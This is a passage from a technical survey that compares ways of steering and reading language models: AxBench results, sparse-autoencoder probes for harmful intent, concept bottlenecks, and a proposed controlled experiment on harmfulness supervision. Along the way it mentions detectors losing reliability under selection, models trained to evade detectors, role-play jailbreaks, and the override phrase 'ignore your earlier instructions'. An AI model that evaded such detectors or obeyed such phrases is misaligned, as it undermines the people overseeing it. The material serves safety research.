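A held-out detector also becomes less reliable as developers use it to choose between models. If a developer trains ten versions of an assistant and releases the one that triggers the fewest alarms, they have selected for models that the detector flags less often, even though no gradient or reward involved it. Checking a random sample of answers by hand avoids this problem, but it is slow. If reviewers find no lies in 300 answers, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate of lying is below about 1%. To show with the same confidence that it is below 1 in 10,000, reviewers would have to find no lies in about 30,000 answers.

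## Tests that compare the approaches directly

Most of the results for these methods come from their developers, who chose the baselines, the data and the measure of success. Fewer studies test several approaches on the same task, and those mostly compare ways of reading or steering a finished model, which takes much less compute than training a large model several times in different ways.

### AxBench

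Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared prompting, fine-tuning, supervised directions and sparse autoencoders on versions of Google's Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters. In the steering test, the model receives an ordinary instruction, such as to write a poem, and has to follow it while working in a separate concept, such as baseball. A language model then rates the answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept (*C*), follows the instruction (*I*) and reads as fluent English (*F*). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

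score = 3 / (1/*C* + 1/*I* + 1/*F*).

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. A method therefore scores zero if it makes the model repeat "baseball" and ignore the instruction.

The same judge scored every method on the same kinds of concepts and instructions, and the trained methods learned from the same 72 examples per concept. Prompting instead used an instruction that another model wrote from the concept's description. The sparse autoencoder learned its features without labels, and a language model named them afterwards. The table gives layer 20 scores for 500 concepts per model.

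| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 0.714 | not reported |
| Fine-tuning small added matrices (LoRA) | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| One direction, trained on example answers (ReFT-r1) | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| One direction, difference of means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |

The difference of means did poorly at controlling the model, but with the same labelled examples it was among the best methods at detecting whether a text contained a concept. The autoencoder was not competitive on either task.

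That result is striking because the concepts came from the autoencoder's own features, so every concept had a matching feature. However, some features may have been misnamed, which would have counted against the autoencoder. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) criticises this choice of concepts because they are often very fine-grained and follow no system. It also objects that the benchmark samples its instructions instead of designing them to test particular concepts.

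### How the ranking changed in 2026

Prompting no longer leads. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, began by measuring what a steering prompt does to a model's activations. They ran the same answer with and without the prompt and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The prompt changed some tokens a great deal and others hardly at all, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. Their replacement lets the strength vary with the activations:

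*h′* = *h* + α · max(0, *w* · *h* + *b*) · *v*.

They trained *w*, *b* and *v* at every layer to reproduce the activations that the prompt caused. On the benchmark's own concepts and examples, this method scored 0.871 on the smaller model and 1.120 on the larger one, higher than prompting on both. The smaller model's answers became noticeably less relevant to the instruction.

Heyman and Vandeputte also provide a better-controlled comparison. The three methods below each add one fixed direction at layer 20 and differ in how the researchers fitted it.

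| The direction is fitted to | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| The difference of means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Make the example answers more likely | 0.504 | 0.633 |
| Reproduce the activations a prompt causes | 0.311 | 0.903 |

On the larger model, changing only the fitting method nearly tripled the score. So the low scores in the original ranking came partly from how researchers had chosen the directions, and don't show that a single direction is too simple to steer with. The best fitting method also differs between the two models, so a ranking from one model may not hold for another.

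In a test more relevant to safety, Heyman and Vandeputte steered three models towards being evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination. They adjusted the steering strength until the answers were as coherent as those from prompting, then compared how strongly the answers showed the trait. Their all-layer method scored 92.5, 96.4 and 83.9 out of 100 on the three models, compared with 91.5, 95.7 and 71.6 for prompting. Steering with an ordinary difference of means scored 29 to 35. These scores measure how well each method brings out a bad trait, and suppressing one may be harder.

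In *Beyond Steering Vector*, Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a single network to steer a model towards any concept from its written description. The network moves the model's activations in three steps and recalculates the direction at each one. On concepts absent from its training, it scored 1.015 on the smaller model, compared with 0.762 for prompting, and 1.113 on the larger model, compared with 1.091. The 0.022 lead on the larger model may be noise, since the 95% confidence interval for the smaller model's score extends about 0.05 either way. The prompting baseline looks reliable, since *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) reran it on the larger model and got 1.079.

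Jin and colleagues kept the benchmark's models, layer and scoring but used far more training data, covering 16,000 concepts. With 1,900 concepts, their method still trailed prompting. As in prompting, a person supplies the concept as text, but the text reaches the model through a trained network instead of through the conversation.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, defended sparse autoencoders. They used posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, which users tag by topic, to find features that were active on posts with a given tag and inactive on others. Steering Gemma 2 9B with these features worked about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark, but less well than prompting.

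Jørgensen and Hansen's comparison changes several things at once. The tags are simpler than the original concepts, and prompting also did better on them. The researchers also tuned the strength for each feature, generating 20 answers at each of 20 strengths. But one control isolates the choice of feature. The selected features steered better than random ones even under their original machine-written names. A developer can evidently get much more from an autoencoder by choosing features with labelled data, but then the method is no longer unsupervised.

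### Detecting harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders could help recognise when a user means harm, especially on unfamiliar data. They expected a classifier that used only a few meaningful features to have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns than one that used thousands of raw numbers.

Both kinds of classifier used activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with the same prompts and labels. The training set had 4,046 prompts. Some harmful requests came with jailbreaks. Some harmless tasks, such as counting the words in a text, included alarming text so that a classifier could not rely on alarming words alone. The unfamiliar test set had 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with two new jailbreaks and two new harmless tasks.

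A linear probe on the raw activations had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on unfamiliar data. The best single autoencoder feature could not fit the training set. About 20 features together could, and they also did well on new prompts of the familiar kind, but they were distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Smith and colleagues had predicted the reverse. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

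Part of the problem was that the autoencoder lost information. Smith and colleagues trained the same kind of linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, so that only the input changed. Performance fell by 0.002 on familiar data and 0.048 on unfamiliar data, so the lost information seems to have mattered mainly for unfamiliar prompts.

The probe's near-perfect score probably overstates how well it would do in practice. Several of the training jailbreaks told the model to play a character, and at least one of the two new ones, "evil confidant", appears to do the same. Other harmfulness probes, such as those in *False Sense of Security*, did much worse on data from other sources. The autoencoder also contributed to the probe's better result. One of its features responded to question marks, which led the researchers to notice that only the harmless examples contained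 questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before training the probe, which might otherwise have learned them.

Smith and colleagues cut back their basic research on sparse autoencoders after this and other negative results. Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, replied that the experiment tested only whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few concepts. He thinks even a perfect autoencoder might not have done better. He would consider it a fairer test to have a person look at the features a classifier uses and remove the irrelevant ones, since this takes advantage of people's ability to understand them. The objection is reasonable, but a developer who needs a harmfulness detector and already has good labels should still start with the linear probe.

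The broader study *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) reached a similar conclusion. Autoencoder probes sometimes outperformed ordinary classifiers on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of those classifiers brought no consistent improvement. Goodfire counters that such comparisons mostly use clean labels and data that hardly changes, so they may underestimate autoencoders. This objection applies less to the harmful intent test, where the data did change and the autoencoder did worse because of it.

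### Keeping discovered features and adding named ones

A developer could also combine the two approaches by keeping an autoencoder's useful features and adding named units for the concepts it missed. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) did this for models that process images.

The researchers first scored each of an autoencoder's 65,536 features on two qualities. *Interpretability* was how closely the feature's activity matched a named concept, according to the image-and-text model CLIP. To measure *steerability*, they showed a model a blank white image, turned the feature up, and asked the model to say in one word what the image showed. Answers closer in meaning to the feature's name scored higher. Only 19% of the features were above average on both qualities.

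The autoencoder had features for 96% of a list of 1,197 simple visual concepts but only 55% of a larger list related to its training images. Kulkarni and colleagues kept the 30,000 features with the best combined scores and added units for missing concepts. They trained the new units to match CLIP's judgements, to help reconstruct the activations, and to keep each concept readable from the reconstruction.

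The combined autoencoder improved interpretability by 32.1% and steerability by 14.5% over the original, averaged across three systems. Both versions used the same activations, but the combined one had additional training and labels from CLIP.

| Units | Interpretability | Steerability (blank image) |
|---|---|---|
| All original features | 0.154 | 0.203 |
| Features they discarded | 0.084 | 0.162 |
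| Features they kept | 0.238 | 0.252 |
| Named units they added | 0.323 | 0.219 |
| Kept and named units together | 0.244 | 0.250 |

Almost all of the improvement came from discarding bad features. Adding the named units raised average interpretability only from 0.238 to 0.244 and slightly lowered steerability. The changes were small partly because the named units make up only about 7% of the final set, based on the averages. They were easier to interpret than the features Kulkarni and colleagues kept, but worse for steering.

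Even in that comparison, the retained features and the named units each had an advantage on at least one test. The researchers used the same kinds of score to choose which features to keep and then to evaluate them. They trained the named units to agree with one version of CLIP and measured interpretability with a larger version. The clearest benefit of adding names is that a developer who needs a particular concept can have a unit for it instead of hoping that the autoencoder found one.

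### How far discovered concepts cover named ones

Rocchi and colleagues measured this kind of coverage using the geometry that bottlenecks and autoencoders share. A *cone* is the set of all vectors that a given set of directions can produce with nonnegative coefficients.

Suppose an autoencoder has found two directions, (1, 0) and (1, 1). Its cone contains every vector whose second number lies between zero and the first. A bottleneck trained on human labels has one concept at (2, 1), which is inside the cone because it is the sum of the two directions. Another, at (0, 1), is outside, and the nearest point in the cone is (0.5, 0.5). *Coverage* compares the squared lengths of these best approximations with those of the concepts themselves:

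coverage = (5 + 0.5) / (5 + 1) = 0.92.

The actual measure also includes a penalty that favours using few directions.

Rocchi and colleagues trained six kinds of autoencoder on three image networks, using the bird photographs from the early bottleneck experiments and the general image collection ImageNet. On the bird photographs, coverage ranged from 0.14 to 0.75, depending on the network and the kind of autoencoder. But an autoencoder with random, untrained directions scored between 0.65 and 0.91 across the two datasets, far above a trained one of the same design. Random directions are spread throughout the space, so their cone is wide and includes many concepts by chance. High coverage is therefore not evidence that an autoencoder has learned the concepts people would name.

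Other measures did favour the trained autoencoders. One was the share of variation in the bottleneck's concept values that a linear formula could predict from all the autoencoder's features together. With one network on ImageNet, trained features predicted 71% of the variation and random ones 32%. On the birds, trained features predicted 96%, but random ones also predicted 85%, so a high figure there means little by itself.

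Individual features matched the named concepts much less well. Rocchi and colleagues paired each feature with the concept it resembled most, then checked how well the concepts paired with an image's 20 most active features matched the image's 20 most active concepts. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement was between 0.09 and 0.17 for the trained autoencoders in this comparison, and between 0.04 and 0.09 for the random ones. Much of the information about the named concepts was spread across many features, so a developer looking for a single feature for "striped breast" would often not find one.

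The bottleneck is also an imperfect standard. The main experiments used joint training, which can cause leakage, so an autoencoder could disagree with the bottleneck and still be closer to the human concept. Researchers can avoid this problem by using synthetic data, where they know the true features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* and found that autoencoders recovered only 9% of the true features.

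### What the comparisons leave out

None of these studies compares a model trained with a named safety concept to an otherwise identical model trained without it. Even the fine-tuning in AxBench starts from a finished model and teaches it to mention a topic. The rankings can help a developer choose a tool for an existing model, but they give little guidance on whether to supervise harmfulness during training.

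These tests also provide little evidence about safety behaviour. The harmful intent study measured detection, not whether the model refused. The two studies that join or compare discovered and named concepts used image networks. Heyman and Vandeputte did test harmful traits, but no one was trying to defeat their steering. An attacker might override a steering prompt by writing "ignore your earlier instructions" and might find it harder to override a change to the activations, but a benchmark without attackers can't measure that difference.

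These tests also leave the model unchanged, so they can't show how well a method works when training rewards the model for evading it. A method that ranks lower on ordinary data could work better under those conditions.

The rankings are harder to interpret because the methods use different amounts of labelled data and computing power. For a new concept, prompting needs a sentence and ReFT-r1 needs dozens of examples. An autoencoder needs a large amount of unlabelled text, but can then be used for thousands of concepts. Giving every method the same number of labels would favour methods designed to use labels, while letting each use its normal resources makes it hard to separate the quality of the method from the effect of those resources. A useful comparison would report results at several levels of labelled data and computing power.

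### An experiment that would isolate the name

To find out what naming a concept adds, a developer would have to give every version of the model the same information and change only where that information is used. Suppose the developer has 10,000 requests labeled for harmfulness. They could use the labels to build preference pairs that favor a refusal when the request is harmful and an answer when it is not, then train all the versions below on those pairs.

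| Version | Additional training | What it controls for |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | |
| B | Predict "harmful" from the activations | |
| C | Predict randomly shuffled labels | Any effect of having a second loss |
| D | Predict an unrelated concept, such as "mentions food" | The benefit of learning any real concept |
| E | As in B, with the answer computed through the harmfulness score | |

Versions A and B receive the same facts about which requests are harmful, because the preferences already reveal them. If B is safer than A, and C and D are not, the developer has good evidence that attaching the name to the model's internal state helped. Comparing E with B would then show the benefit of making the answer depend on the named score. Since E also needs an unlabelled channel to write fluent text, B should have one of the same size.

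Yang and colleagues came close to this kind of control by replacing specific harmful concepts with a stock phrase, but those concepts were part of the text the model learned to write.

All five versions should start from the same weights and train for the same number of steps. The developer should put as much effort into tuning A as into tuning the others, because an untuned baseline is easy to beat. Each version needs several runs with different random seeds so that one lucky run doesn't decide the result.

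The developer should compare the models' rates of harmful answers only after matching how often they refuse harmless requests. If B refuses 95% of harmful requests and 20% of harmless ones, while A refuses 90% and 5%, B may just be more cautious. Adjusting each model until it refuses 5% of harmless requests rules out that explanation. Detecting small differences also requires a large test. Reliably distinguishing a 5% rate of harmful answers from a 3% rate takes about 1,500 harmful prompts per version.

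The tests should then cover the conditions that current comparisons omit:

- harmful requests from new sources, including some that contain no alarming words
- attackers who have the same time and access to attack each version
- the same further fine-tuning for every version, followed by a retest
- reinforcement learning that rewards harmful answers when a detector misses them, with a held-out detector and human reviewers to check the results.

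The developer should also change the harmfulness signal by hand in B and E and see whether the answers change. If B turns out safer even though its answers don't depend on the signal, the labels were still useful, but the developer can't rely on the signal to explain or control a refusal.
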